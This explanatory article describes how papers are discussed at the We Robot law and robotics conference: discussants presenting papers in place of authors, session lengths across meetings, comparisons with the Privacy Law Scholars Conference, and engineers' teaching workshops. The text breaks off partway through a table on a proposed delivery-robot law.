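# How papers are discussed at We Robot: advance reading, discussants and the part played by roboticists

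## What is We Robot, and what happens when a paper is discussed there?

We Robot is an annual conference on law, policy and robotics. The organizers put the full papers online in advance and urge all attendees to read them. In a single-paper session, which lasts about an hour, a discussant normally presents the paper instead of the author. The discussant summarizes the paper, says what is good in it and criticizes it. The author replies briefly, and then the discussion opens to the audience. The rule that authors do not present their own papers does not cover panels, which are longer sessions where two or more papers on a theme share a discussant or moderator.

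Three legal scholars, Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr, founded We Robot in 2012. They wanted lawyers and engineers to think together early on about the conflicts robots would bring, according to net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), by the journalist Wendy Grossman, who has followed every meeting but one. The University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* page lists Froomkin, who teaches there, as the sole founder. The first meeting took place in Miami, and the University of Miami has hosted four more. In other years the conference has gone to Stanford, Yale, Boston University, the University of Washington, and Ottawa and Windsor in Canada. The organizers skipped 2024 to get back to an April date, after the pandemic had pushed the 2020 meeting to September.

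The Robotics and AI Law Society hosted the fourteenth meeting in Berlin on 24 and 25 April 2026. The final program of We Robot (2026) had 15 papers across four single-paper sessions and four panels. The fifteenth meeting will run at the University of Oxford from 22 to 24 April 2027, with a workshop on the first day, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027* page.

### From abstract to finished draft

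A paper for the We Robot conference in Berlin started as an abstract, due on 17 November 2025, a little over five months before the conference. In the call for papers, the organizers asked for 500 to 1,000 words and warned that they would reject longer abstracts unread. They also asked for up to five key references to help them place the paper in its literature.

Proposers had to leave names off the proposal. On a separate sheet, again without names or institutions, they listed each contributor's current job title, for example "Associate Professor of Anthropology". The organizers explained that when proposals were fully anonymous in past years, they could not tell whether a proposal came from one person or a group, or whether the people behind an ambitious interdisciplinary plan had the experience to carry it out. The job titles give reviewers some of that information but make proposals slightly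 less anonymous, since in a young field a job title and a topic will sometimes be enough to guess the person.

A program committee of scholars and practitioners then selected the papers. The call listed 26 members, among them Froomkin and Calo, the roboticist Bill Smart of Oregon State University and a former official of Germany's digital ministry. The committee works from abstracts, so it may give a slot to a paper that has not been written yet. Authors could expect an answer by mid-January, according to the Berlin hosts' We Robot page. The full paper was due on 17 March, which gave them about two months to write and was 38 days before the first session.

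The deadline matters more at We Robot than at most conferences, where an author who is late with a paper can usually still give a talk about it. At We Robot, a late paper leaves the discussant with nothing to summarize and the audience with nothing to read. The organizers would therefore grant extensions only with prior approval, and a late author risked losing their place in the program. If the full paper arrived on time, all its authors attended free, and one of them could also get lodging and domestic airfare, or at least part of an international fare, as far as funds allowed.

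For Oxford, the Institute for Ethics in AI has kept the anonymous abstract but cut its maximum length to 750 words. A person may submit one abstract as sole author and up to three as co-author. The paper must not be published or forthcoming elsewhere, so its author should still be able to change it when the discussant receives it. The organizers ask authors to declare whether and how they used AI in the submission. They may run papers through AI detection but promise to treat the result as "instructive but not determinative".

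The time attendees get to read the papers has varied. We Robot (2014) gave them two weeks. According to its program page, We Robot (2016) would make its eleven papers available about three weeks ahead. Some authors kept revising after that. The page marks one paper as updated on 28 March, five days before its session, so an early reader may have prepared from an older draft. The organizers also recognized that some attendees might not have time to do the reading. Their *WeRobot 2014* list of frequently asked questions includes one from an imagined attendee who has no time for the papers and wants a cheat sheet. The organizers answered "Not exactly" and pointed to the short summaries on the conference blog.

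### Finding the discussants

In 2014 the organizers published a short description of the discussant's job, which is still the fullest account of how a session works. They explained that they select an expert, who may be a scholar or a practitioner, to discuss each paper. Anyone could suggest a name or volunteer through the portal used to submit abstracts. The submission form also had a box for people proposing a paper to tick if they were willing to serve as a discussant.

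That box solved a practical problem. The conference had been receiving far more proposals than it could accept, so it was rejecting proposals from people who knew the field and wanted to come. The organizers reported that some of those people "did great work as discussants". A rejected author who accepts the offer speaks at the front of the room, but about someone else's paper.

The call for Berlin contains no such invitation, and judging by the program, the organizers seem to have found most of their discussants among people already involved in the conference. Of the eight people who served, including those on panels, five also sat on the program committee. A sixth, AJung Moon of McGill University, had co-written a paper for one of the panels. There was similar overlap in 2016, when Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, discussed a paper by Moon and Jason Millar on the Friday and had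 his own paper discussed on the Saturday. The overlap is convenient, since these people are coming anyway and know what the job involves, but it also means that a discussant may well have helped to choose the paper under discussion.

### The session, minute by minute

Discussants speak first, and We Robot's *Discussants and Moderators*, a page for the 2016 meeting, calls them "the lead speakers in their session". The discussant starts by summarizing the paper's main themes for an audience in which some people know the text well and others have skimmed it or not opened it. The discussant then gives what the 2014 description calls "an appreciation and critique", saying what the paper achieves and where it falls short. The author speaks next, to answer the discussant's comments. All of this takes about 15 minutes. The chair then opens the floor to comments and questions for the rest of the slot.

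The author and discussant share fifteen minutes. If the author takes five, the discussant has ten to summarize and criticize the paper, which is enough to remind people of its argument but hardly enough to teach it to them. The format therefore relies on people reading the paper in advance. In *We Robot 2016 News* (2016), a post on his blog, Froomkin told people who were coming, or following online, to read as many of the papers as they could, because the session "works better if you've read the paper in advance".

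In an ordinary conference talk, the author speaks first and longest, usually with slides, and decides which parts of the paper the audience will hear about. Questions get whatever time remains, and most of the people asking them know only what they have just heard. At We Robot, the discussant decides what the paper's main point is, and the author learns along with the audience how an expert reader has understood it. If the discussant has misread the argument, the author's reply is the first chance to correct it.

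The difference in time is large. Each single-paper session in Berlin lasted an hour, so if the 2014 timing were followed, the audience would get about 45 minutes. Session lengths varied more in 2016. Nine papers had sessions to themselves, and their lengths, based on the program, were as follows.

| Length of slot | Papers in 2016 | Left after the first 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 4 | 60 minutes |
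| 60 minutes | 2 | 45 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 3 | 30 minutes |

Over the two days, that adds up to seven hours of open discussion out of nine and a quarter, again about three quarters. These figures come from a timetable, and the real ones were probably somewhat lower, because sessions start late and discussants run over. The author also answers questions during open discussion, so the audience does not do all the talking then.

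### Two papers from 2016

The first session of the 2016 conference, on Friday 1 April, was on a paper by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, which introduced the term "moral crumple zone". The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argued that a human operator can end up absorbing the blame when a highly automated system fails, taking the moral and legal penalties despite having had little control over what happened. According to *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the summary We Robot's organizers published beforehand, Elish would discuss historical cases from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare.

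The discussant was Rebecca Crootof, then a doctoral candidate in law at Yale. Crootof worked on law and new technology and had recently written about who should pay when a machine does harm, and how autonomous weapons might lead to an international law of torts. That made Crootof a sensible choice to respond to an argument about blame by Elish, an anthropologist. The summary on the conference site said that Elish would "present" the paper, apparently out of habit, since Froomkin's post that March had repeated that We Robot authors do not present their own papers. Under the format, Crootof opened with the summary and critique, Elish replied, and the audience had the rest of a 75-minute slot. Robohub's *Considering the future of law and robotics* (2016) included the session in a video recap ten days later. Grossman's column on that year's meeting, net.wars' *Humans all the way down* (2016),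 explains Elish's idea at some length but doesn't report how Crootof and the audience responded.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the journal version of the paper, Elish (2019) thanks Crootof by name, along with Kerr, Calo, Froomkin and the We Robot community. (The article dates the presentation to 2015, but the conference program puts it in 2016.) The cases had changed by then. The article examines the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, then turns to self-driving cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. That crash happened two years after the Miami session, and three anonymous reviewers had also commented on the text. Given the thanks, the discussion was probably useful to Elish, but they don't show whether any particular change came from Crootof or anyone else in the room.

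The discussion at a session the following day is better documented. In "Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?", Asaro argued that a police robot probably would not stop and search people more fairly than human officers do. The discussant was Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami. According to net.wars, Franks said that concerns like Asaro's made her skeptical of techno-optimism, because people cannot take themselves completely out of the system: "It's humans all the way down."

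A lawyer from Jamaica in the audience then asked how anyone could eliminate racism without really understanding what it is, and why "the robot" was white. The robot was Pepper, a humanoid machine that its manufacturer had brought to the conference. The manufacturer answered on Twitter that white "looks clean". Another audience member, who had grown up in Latin America, found the whole discussion frustrating. He said he had believed that he could "code blind" and so defeat bias with technology "until I read this paper", and he both thanked Asaro and swore at him. His remark shows that he had read the paper, but one remark in a columnist's report is thin evidence about the habits of a whole audience.

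## How closely has the conference kept to the rule?

The organizers wrote the rule down before the first We Robot. In November 2011 the University of Miami School of Law issued a call for papers for a conference the following April and promised a discussant for every accepted paper. Attendees were to read the papers in advance. The discussant would "present and comment the paper" in no more than ten minutes, the author would have at most five to respond, and the discussant would then moderate the discussion.

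At least one session in 2012 went more or less as planned. The philosopher Samir Chopra was the discussant for a paper by Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, on liability for injuries caused by sophisticated robots. In *We Robot 2012*, a blog post from the same day, Chopra (2012) reported having "presented and discussed" the paper, with slides, and found this far harder than presenting one's own work. Hubbard had argued that robots with emergent behavior would force changes in the law of torts. Chopra asked how the law should recognize emergence and what it should mean by autonomy, since some humans would not count as autonomous under definitions such as Kant's. Part of the discussion that followed was about whether it helps to compare robots to animals or children. Chopra doesn't mention a reply from Hubbard.

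Most papers at that meeting had no discussant, though. The program of We Robot (2012) had twelve papers, and only five got their own session and discussant, including one by Kerr and Jason Millar that Froomkin discussed. The organizers put the other seven into two panels, on social issues and military robotics. Each panel had a moderator but no discussant, and the call had not mentioned panels. Three more sessions were talks by people describing their own projects. In the notes to their video archive, the organizers later wrote that "most" presentations had begun with the discussant. Even that slightly overstated the practice, since only five of the ten sessions had one.

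### Stanford in 2013

The second meeting may have followed the rule less closely. Robohub's session list for it has no discussants, and each of the five papers with its own session had a "commentator" or a "moderator" instead. The legal scholar Kate Darling wrote in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) that Woodrow Hartzog and Greg Conti "presented their paper" on turning laws into computer code. AJung Moon wrote in another Robohub post a few days later that Diana Cooper, then a law student, had presented a proposed license for open-source robots.

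The word "presented" is weak evidence, because Darling wrote in the same post that Hartzog, Conti and their co-authors had also "presented" a paper in Miami the year before, and that paper had a discussant, Mary Anne Franks. The rest of Darling's account is more suggestive, because it reads like a talk by the authors followed by a response. Darling first described the authors' experiment, in which 52 programmers wrote code to issue speeding tickets from the same driving data and ended up with different numbers of tickets. Darling then reported the problems the authors raised, followed by a comment from the moderator, Harry Surden, that tax software already turns law into code. However, Darling could have taken the details of the experiment from the paper.

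The job titles don't settle the matter either, because Froomkin is the "commentator" on Cooper's paper in Robohub's session list but the "moderator" in Moon's post.

### Panels, and "most" authors

By 2014 the organizers had written down the exception for panels, but they did not always mention it. Their description of the discussant's job limited the rule to single-paper sessions, but in We Robot's *WeRobot 2014 Conference Videos* (2014), a page that includes answers to attendees' questions, they wrote simply that "presenters do not present their own papers". The exception applied to more than half the papers that year, since eight of the fifteen in the program of We Robot (2014) were on panels.

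The organizers continued to promise more than this in their calls for papers. The 2015 call, as posted by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2014), again promised a discussant for every paper, with the same limits of ten and five minutes. For 2018, the We Robot organizers defined scholarly papers as works "presented by a discussant instead of the author(s)". They also described reading the papers as a condition of attending and raised the discussant's limit to fifteen minutes.

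Sessions became shorter even as the discussant and author got more time. In 2012 and 2014, every single-paper session lasted 75 minutes, which left an hour for the audience. In 2018, all but one lasted 60 minutes, and the discussant and author could take up to 20 of them. If they used all 20, the audience had 40 minutes, a third less than before, though the rule about who presents had not changed.

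The wording became more cautious the following year. In *We Robot 2019*, a notice urging attendees to read the papers, the organizers wrote that "other than on panels, most authors do not present their papers". Since panels were already excepted, "most" must have meant that some authors with their own sessions could present too, but the organizers didn't explain when. In *Important #WeRobot Meeting Information*, written for the 2021 meeting, they again wrote that "in most cases" authors do not deliver their papers, but didn't mention panels.

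### Four papers in an hour

Panels were not the only sessions that papers had to share. On the first morning of We Robot (2018), the organizers held a one-hour lightning round for four papers:

- Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey on legal remedies when robots do harm
- Karen Levy on AI and low-wage work in trucking
- Chelsey Colbert on data protection in autonomous vehicles
- Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo on anonymous speech by robots

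Two discussants, Sue Glueck of Microsoft and Dan Siciliano of Stanford, shared the four papers. The program doesn't show whether they or the authors introduced the papers. The usual procedure cannot have applied in full, because the discussants and authors alone would have needed 20 minutes a paper, or 80 minutes in all, and only 60 were available.

In two other hour-long sessions on the same program, a pair of papers shared one discussant. The organizers later called such pairs "dual sessions" and gave them 75 minutes. We Robot (2023) had two, one on safety and one on the European Union's AI Act, each with a single discussant. Pairing papers on one subject lets the discussant compare them but halves the time for each. Neither the 2014 description nor the 2019 notice explicitly mentions pairs, so it is unclear whether the organizers treated them as small panels or as single-paper sessions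 with an extra paper.

### The online meetings of 2020 and 2021

The pandemic forced the organizers to choose which parts of the format to keep. For We Robot (2020), they worked with authors and discussants over the summer to record twelve sessions, then released the videos on YouTube at set times over three days in September. According to the organizers, in each video the discussant presented the author's work and suggested improvements, the author responded, and the two then had a conversation. Viewers could comment under the video or on Twitter, using the session's hashtag. The only live events were a launch, a closing event and a virtual happy hour.

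The recorded conversations of 2020 kept the discussant's part of the format but gave up most of the audience's. Viewers could write to the author and one another, but they could not change the direction of a conversation recorded weeks or months earlier. However, 2020 may have been stricter about who presents than the meetings held in person. The organizers' description covers both "paper sessions and panels", and one of the panels had four papers. If the description is accurate for that panel, the discussant, Ann Bartow, had to present all four.

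In 2021 the meeting was online again, but live discussion came back. The organizers used the conference platform Whova and returned to the usual order. Attendees could also write to each other during the sessions, and after the workshop day We Robot (2021) reported that this "back-channel" discussion had been "in full form".

### How many papers get their own session

The table covers nine of the fourteen meetings and leaves out posters, demonstrations and talks without a paper. The 2013 figures come from Robohub's session list and the rest from the conference programs.

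| Meeting | Papers | With their own session | Sharing a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Miami | 12 | 5 (42%) | 7 in two panels |
| 2013, Stanford | 9 | 5 (56%) | 4 in two panels |
| 2014, Miami | 15 | 7 (47%) | 8 in two panels |
| 2016, Miami | 11 | 9 (82%) | 2 in one panel |
| 2018, Stanford | 16 | 8 (50%) | 4 in a lightning round, 4 in two pairs |
| 2020, online | 17 | 9 (53%) | 4 in one panel, 4 in two pairs |
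| 2023, Boston | 11 | 7 (64%) | 4 in two pairs |
| 2025, Windsor | 14 | 7 (50%) | 7 in three panels |
| 2026, Berlin | 15 | 4 (27%) | 11 in four panels |

Of the 120 papers, 61 had a session to themselves, so the format We Robot is known for can be confirmed for only about half of them. That share has not steadily risen or fallen over the years. The 2016 meeting, where Elish and Asaro had their papers discussed, came unusually close to giving every paper its own session. Berlin was the furthest from doing so, but the first meeting also had most of its papers on panels.

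The number of papers explains part of this. Berlin had fifteen papers and twelve hours of paper sessions and panels, so each paper could not have had an hour. But the organizers could still choose how to divide the time. In 2018 the organizers at Stanford had sixteen papers and eleven and a quarter hours, and they gave eight papers a session each by squeezing the other eight into three hours. Berlin's organizers gave fewer papers their own session but made the panels two hours long. A paper on a three-paper panel there had 40 minutes on average, compared with less than 23 for a paper on the four-paper military panel of 2012.

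Panels have also moved closer to the single-paper format by replacing moderators with discussants, who respond to the papers as well as keeping order. The panels of 2012 and 2014 had moderators, whom the organizers called the "ringmasters of their panels" in 2014. The 2016 panel on autonomous vehicles had a discussant, and so did every panel in 2020, in 2025 and in Berlin.

The programs list names, titles and times but not the order of speakers, so it is harder to tell whether a panel's discussant speaks first. The discussant might summarize three papers in turn before the authors reply, or might respond after three short talks. A two-hour panel has time for either, since at the usual fifteen minutes a paper, the discussant and authors would need 45 minutes for three papers, leaving 75 for the audience.

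### Who spoke first in Berlin?

It is also unclear whether authors or discussants presented the four papers in Berlin that had their own sessions. In the program, the We Robot organizers described the conference as "structured around individual paper presentations and panel discussions", and in the call for papers they offered travel money to "one paper presenter". Taken literally, both phrases suggest that authors presented. But at We Robot, "presenter" has often just meant the author. In 2018, for example, the organizers promised to pay the travel costs of "presenters and discussants" in the same call that said the discussant would present the paper.

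A notice from Brown University has the same problem. Before the meeting, CNTR (2026), a technology research center there, announced that its postdoctoral researcher Isaac Sheidlower would "discuss and present" a paper on who should own robots. The paper had its own session, with Calo as discussant. Whoever wrote the notice may not have known about the rule, and universities describe almost any conference appearance this way.

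Grossman attended and wrote about several of the papers in the net.wars column *The railway and the balloon*. One, by Tomomi Ota and Rikiya Yamamoto, proposes new "laws of robotics" based on practical experience, and had its own session with Moon as discussant. Grossman recounted Ota's description of living with a Pepper robot and taking it shopping, to restaurants and on public transport, and wrote that this account "led AJung Moon to wonder" whether a future full of robots is desirable. The wording suggests that Ota spoke before Moon, but it is weak evidence of the order, because Moon would have read the paper beforehand and Grossman was writing a column about ideas, not minutes of the session. The column is better evidence that criticism was still part of the discussant's job, since Moon pointed out that people had published more than 100 sets of principles and ethical frameworks since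 2018.

Video is the better way to check the order of speakers, and it is available for some years. The organizers put recordings of the 2012 and 2014 sessions online, Robohub did the same for 2013, and Windsor Law's *We Robot 2025* (2025) links to a video of every paper session and panel from that meeting.

The Institute for Ethics in AI has not yet announced how the sessions at Oxford will run. Its call for papers doesn't mention discussants or who presents, and neither did Berlin's. The early calls explained the rule, but a newcomer who read only the Oxford call could reasonably start preparing a talk. The hosts may be assuming the usual format, but the four people they have listed on the program committee so far are all at Oxford, and neither Froomkin nor Calo is among them.

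## Why have someone else present the paper, and does the reasoning hold?

The organizers have explained the format only in short notices, mostly by saying that it improves the discussion. In 2014 they wrote that attendees have the papers in advance, "so discussions can get pretty lively". In *We Robot 2016 News*, Froomkin wrote that going straight to the discussant makes for "a much more substantive session". The conference site used the same wording (We Robot, 2016).

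The fullest explanation is in *We Robot 2019*, which Froomkin also posted on his blog. The organizers assume that everyone "has done their homework", so they see no need for a talk that repeats the paper. They also keep the discussant's remarks short, to take advantage of "the terrific people who come to We Robot". They admit that people who haven't read the papers "won't be ready to take full part".

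These are good reasons to cut the author's talk, but they don't explain why someone else should give the summary. If everyone has read the paper, the organizers could let the author introduce it for five minutes, or go straight to questions. None of the three founders appears to have published a fuller explanation, so any further reasons are guesswork.

### What a reader from another field can add

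One possible reason is that the audience is so mixed. In *The Algernon problem* (2019), Grossman wrote that sociologists, economists and activists had joined the engineers, computer scientists, lawyers and "the odd philosopher" at that year's meeting. A lawyer writing for such a group can't easily tell which parts an engineer won't follow. An engineer's summary shows the lawyer which claims were understood, while the lawyer's own summary would leave the gaps hidden because the lawyer knows what belongs in them. The Midwest Political Science Association also values a reader's view of a paper in ordinary sessions. Its *Before the Conference* advises people giving feedback to pick out "what you took to be the most important points" rather than summarize the whole paper.

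A critique also gives the audience something to argue about. People may spend the first few questions after an ordinary talk checking that they understood it. If they have also heard a critique, they know two views of the paper and can take a side, even if the subject isn't their own. Chopra, the discussant for Hubbard's paper in 2012, wrote of trying to raise questions that could "spur on some discussion".

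No organizer appears to have made either argument in print. The first argument also depends on the discussant coming from a different field than the author, and the organizers promise only an expert. Some early discussants did come from a different field. Chopra, a philosopher, discussed a law professor's paper, while Crootof and Franks, both lawyers, discussed papers by an anthropologist and a philosopher.

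### An older conference with the same rule

In a 2024 newsletter of the American Society of Health Economists (ASHEcon), one experienced discussant called it "very rare" for a discussant to present the paper and the author only to respond. In privacy law, however, this format has been normal since 2008, when the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (PLSC) began, four years before We Robot.

In its guide for newcomers, PLSC tells authors not to present their papers or even prepare comments. A commentator summarizes the draft in three to five minutes, as a refresher for people who have already read it, and then gives feedback for five to seven. Commentators usually keep to broad points and send small corrections privately. The author may respond for three to five minutes, but some prefer to go straight to the discussion to hear more from participants. The commentator then manages the queue of speakers.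 Participants turn up their name cards to speak, those who haven't spoken yet can go ahead of those who have, and the commentator cuts off anyone who rambles.

This is very close to We Robot's original plan, in which the discussant had ten minutes and then moderated. But PLSC's organizers put more emphasis on helping the author. They tell authors that the workshop is "ultimately for your benefit", whereas We Robot's notices are mainly about a better session for the people attending. PLSC's organizers also come close to the argument about a mixed audience when they write in *About Us* that they want practitioners from many backgrounds to subject academic work to "rigorous interrogation". However, they are explaining whom they invite, not why authors don't present.

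PLSC restricts drafts to participants and does not post them online. People may not cite a draft without the author's permission, and they may use what they hear in a session but not reveal who said it. We Robot's papers and many of its recordings are public, so an author takes a bigger risk by sharing a half-formed idea there.

PLSC also runs many sessions at once. The program in *2026 Privacy Law Scholars Conference* (2026) lists ten papers for the first 75-minute slot, each with its own room and commentator. This lets the organizers give every workshop paper a full session without using panels. We Robot holds its sessions one after another, so everyone can hear every discussion, but many papers have to share a session.

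We Robot may have copied PLSC, but no founder appears to have said so. The founders certainly knew the other conference, though the evidence for this dates from 2014, two years after We Robot began. PLSC's program for that year lists Froomkin as commenter on a paper about automated scoring by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, Calo as commenter for a session on two papers, and Kerr as a participant. One paper, on surveillance by automated systems, was discussed at both conferences that year, at We Robot in April and at PLSC in June. The organizers of PLSC's European offshoot, by contrast, wrote in a call for abstracts on the website of NJB, a Dutch law journal, that they were following the format of PLSC in the United States.

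### What if people haven't done the reading?

The format requires a lot of reading. According to CSPRI's *Privacy Law Scholars Conference* (2020), a notice from an institute at George Washington University, participants usually need one and a half to two days to read eight papers, one for each session. At that rate, the fifteen papers in Berlin would take about three to four days. Many attendees probably read only some of them and rely on the discussant's few minutes of presentation for the rest.

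Herbert Jack Rotfeld, a marketing professor at Auburn University, thinks discussants are a poor use of time when the audience hasn't read the papers. Rotfeld (2015) is the published version of a speech he gave as a discussant, *How Discussants Prevent Discussion (And Why They Shouldn't)*. In it he complained that discussants had become critics "searching for bad things to say", and that the session was often over by the time they finished. He saw no point in reviewing a paper for an audience that might never get to read it.

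Much of this objection doesn't apply to We Robot. In the sessions Rotfeld described, the discussant spoke after the authors had given their talks. At We Robot, the discussant's presentation replaces the authors' talk, and the audience has had a chance to read the paper. Rotfeld also recalled, jokingly placing it in the distant past, that discussants used to summarize the papers and then "start the ball rolling" for questions. That is much closer to what We Robot asks of discussants. But the objection still applies to anyone who hasn't read the paper. They get a short summary and a critique of an unfamiliar argument, and might have learned more from a twenty-minute talk by the author.

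### The discussant's influence

A discussant can also get the paper wrong. Rotfeld had seen discussants offer criticism despite a "total misunderstanding of the paper", and at one conference met two people who said they knew nothing about the papers they had to discuss. A misreading does more damage at We Robot because the discussant's summary comes first. Chopra, aware of this responsibility, reported trying to present Hubbard's work "as comprehensively and fairly as possible".

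If the discussant's summary contains a mistake, the author or anyone else who has read the paper can correct it. The author may also learn something useful, since other readers could make the same mistake. But an author who spends the short reply correcting the summary has little time left to answer the criticism.

Even an accurate discussant may have too much influence over the discussion that follows. No one is known to have made this complaint about We Robot, but peer review offers some related evidence. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the first person to speak sways the decision on a paper. They ran the trial at ICML, a large machine learning conference, using borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed. For one group of papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to start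 the discussion and the most negative one to join in afterwards. For the other group, they reversed the order. If reviewers tended to follow the first speaker, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group.

Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence that the first reviewer to speak in a peer-review discussion swayed the outcome. That is mildly reassuring for We Robot, but those reviewers had all read the paper and written down their opinions before the discussion began. People who come to a We Robot session without having read the paper have no opinion of their own yet. The trial also measured decisions to accept or reject papers, and a discussant could leave everyone's verdict unchanged while keeping the whole hour on one section of the paper.

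### What authors give up

Having someone else present the paper may disadvantage newer scholars most, because they often go to conferences to become better known. A doctoral student who would otherwise have had twenty minutes to impress an audience gets about five, and has to spend them responding to criticism. Nobody appears to have publicly made this complaint about We Robot either.

The best evidence on the value of presenting at a conference comes from political science. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting, which created a natural experiment. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) analyzed 29,142 articles using a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes change over time in an affected group and an unaffected one. They estimated that presenting an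 article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

Newcomers may benefit most from presenting at conferences. In an early version of the study, the economists found that articles gained 17 to 26 downloads on average in the 15 months after a presentation, according to Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences' impact*. The authors whose downloads rose were newcomers and people from lower-tier institutions. But the study looked at ordinary conferences, so it can't separate the value of giving a talk from the value of meeting people and having them discuss the paper. De Leon and McQuillin stress short face-to-face interactions, which We Robot has plenty of. If those matter most, newcomers lose little when someone else presents their paper there.

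Newer scholars who don't present their own papers still benefit in other ways. An expert has to read their paper closely, which a talk cannot guarantee. They can also be discussants themselves, as Crootof was while still a doctoral candidate. The organizers of PLSC describe it as an entry point for junior scholars, although authors give no talks there.

Authors also have to finish early. This excludes people whose results will only be ready in time for the meeting, and it leaves a paper on a fast-moving subject slightly out of date when people discuss it. Late revisions like those in 2016 can bring a paper up to date, but some people will already have read the earlier draft. The benefit of the early deadline is that authors get comments on a complete draft while they can still change it before publication.

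### Do discussants make papers better?

In *Informal Intellectual Collaboration with Central Colleagues*, the economists Georg, Opolot and Rose (2017) studied whether it matters who the discussant is, using the summer institutes of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization. They mapped who had thanked whom for comments in 5,808 finance articles to find the most central economists in the network. It is normally hard to tell whether well-connected commenters improve papers or good authors know more people. But authors at the summer institutes don't usually control who their discussant is, so the comparison is fairer. A discussant whose centrality rank was 10% above average was associated with 1.4% more citations and a 5% higher probability of publication in a top journal.

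The same economists later compared papers with and without a discussant. A conference version of *Discussants* (Georg, Opolot and Rose, 2019) matched articles of similar quality and found that having a discussant raised a paper's chance of appearing in a prestigious journal but not its citation count. The journal version (Rose, Opolot and Georg, 2022) again found an advantage in publication, which was larger when the discussant had published more or had more experience as an editor. It found no evidence that discussants increase a paper's citations by spreading the word about it, so the benefit seems to come from their feedback.

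This supports We Robot's decision to find an expert for a paper, but not its decision to drop the author's talk. At a 2024 NBER meeting on law and economics, the author had 30 minutes to present and the discussant had about 12 to comment. If the sessions in these studies ran similarly, the authors had both a talk and a discussant. To test We Robot's rule, someone would have to compare sessions in which the author speaks first with sessions in which the discussant does, and ideally check how many people had read the paper.

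No one appears to have published such a study, or any other, of We Robot's format. The past programs offer a rough comparison, since about half the papers had their own session and the rest shared one. But the organizers chose which papers got their own session, so if those papers did better later, it might only be because they were stronger to begin with.

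## How do roboticists and engineers take part?

The organizers still describe We Robot as a meeting of people who build robots and people who make rules for them. According to the University of Miami's *We Robot 2019 April 11* (2018), Froomkin announced the 2019 conference by saying that it "fosters conversations between the people designing, building, and deploying robots" and those who influence the legal and social structures around them. We Robot's call for the Berlin conference uses nearly the same wording. Grossman recalled in net.wars' *Predatory inclusion* that bringing the two groups together was novel in 2012.

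Froomkin's *We Robot 2016 Call for Papers & Participation* also encouraged legal scholars and roboticists to write together. At the 2015 meeting, Froomkin had argued for mixing the two groups, saying that if "just one lawyer" had been present when engineers created the internet's domain name system, that lawyer would have spotted problems that people have been struggling with ever since. We Robot usually meets at a law school, so it is more likely to be short of engineers than lawyers. Engineers come as teachers, exhibitors, authors and discussants, but they have taught far more than they have served as discussants.

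### Acting out a robot

Engineers do much of their teaching on the workshop day, before the main conference. The organizers explained in the workshop schedule for We Robot (2019) that people come from so many fields that they need introductions to the basics to have "a common vocabulary". The 2016 meeting had four consecutive workshops on the legal, social, technical and financial sides of robotics, and Bill Smart ran the technical one.

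Smart used people to show how a robot works. Their task is to pick up a box lid from a chair. Three people link up in a row, with the middle one acting as the robot's vision system and the other two as its arms. A fourth person, the brain, stands in a corner facing away and can only ask yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the box more than five feet away?", and give simple orders, such as "Turn 30 degrees." In net.wars' *The lab and the world*, Grossman invited readers to try this at home and watch the robot head off in the wrong direction and fall over the furniture.

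The brain in this exercise knows what a chair is but has to ask the right question to find out where one is. Smart made a similar point about instructions. A person told to drive at "a reasonable speed" will usually understand "reasonable" much as the person giving the order does. For a robot, Smart said, someone has to specify the limits of "reasonable" to within a millimeter. If lawmakers don't choose the number, an engineer will have to. The 52 programmers in the 2013 experiment on speeding tickets faced the same problem, and their programs gave different results.

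That was Smart's view of robots in 2016. Language models can now interpret an instruction like "drive at a reasonable speed" without being given a number, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether to accept that interpretation.

The organizers had advertised other activities besides the human robot. According to We Robot's *William D. Smart on “The Robot Revolution has been Rescheduled”*, participants would build a complete mobile robot, give it a simple task and "laugh at it when it fails". They would also try to trick a robot speed camera into not giving them a ticket.

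### Sensors and black jeans

In 2018 Smart taught a 75-minute workshop with Cindy Grimm, a colleague at Oregon State. They told participants that all sensors are "noisy, late, and wrong", according to net.wars' *Late, noisy, and wrong* (2018). A sensor produces only an electrical signal, and engineers have to work out the light or pressure from it using physics and assumptions.

A group of participants acted out LIDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The device sends out a pulse and counts the oscillations of a crystal until the light returns, so it cannot measure a time shorter than one oscillation. Grimm then described how this type of sensor can fail to detect legs. Smart and Grimm had used one in an art installation and found that it didn't work in Portland because so many people there wore black jeans, which presumably reflect too little light. A law requiring sidewalk robots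 to keep away from pedestrians would depend on sensors like that one.

The workshop took place less than a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Grossman concluded that people should stop saying that LIDAR "sees" the road or that software "recognizes" an image, because such words make it easy to overestimate the technology. Some of the day's examples were about the systems of the time, including the claim that a self-driving car taught all the roads in San Francisco would know nothing about driving in Portland.

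### Writing a law for delivery robots

The 2021 workshops, held online, covered the wording of laws in more depth. According to We Robot's *#WeRobot Features Workshops Today*, Smart and Grimm planned to use demonstrations and common apps to show that robots fail differently from people, then ask what a "reasonable good-faith effort" means for a robotic system. In the next workshop, Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger planned to put lawyers, roboticists and people from other fields into teams to draft legislation.

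Hartzog gave participants a proposed city law for small delivery robots. net.wars' *Is the juice worth the squeeze?* (2021) describes its provisions and the problems with them.

| Proposed rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Robots may travel at up to 15 miles an hour | This is dangerous on a crowded sidewalk and in some bike lanes |
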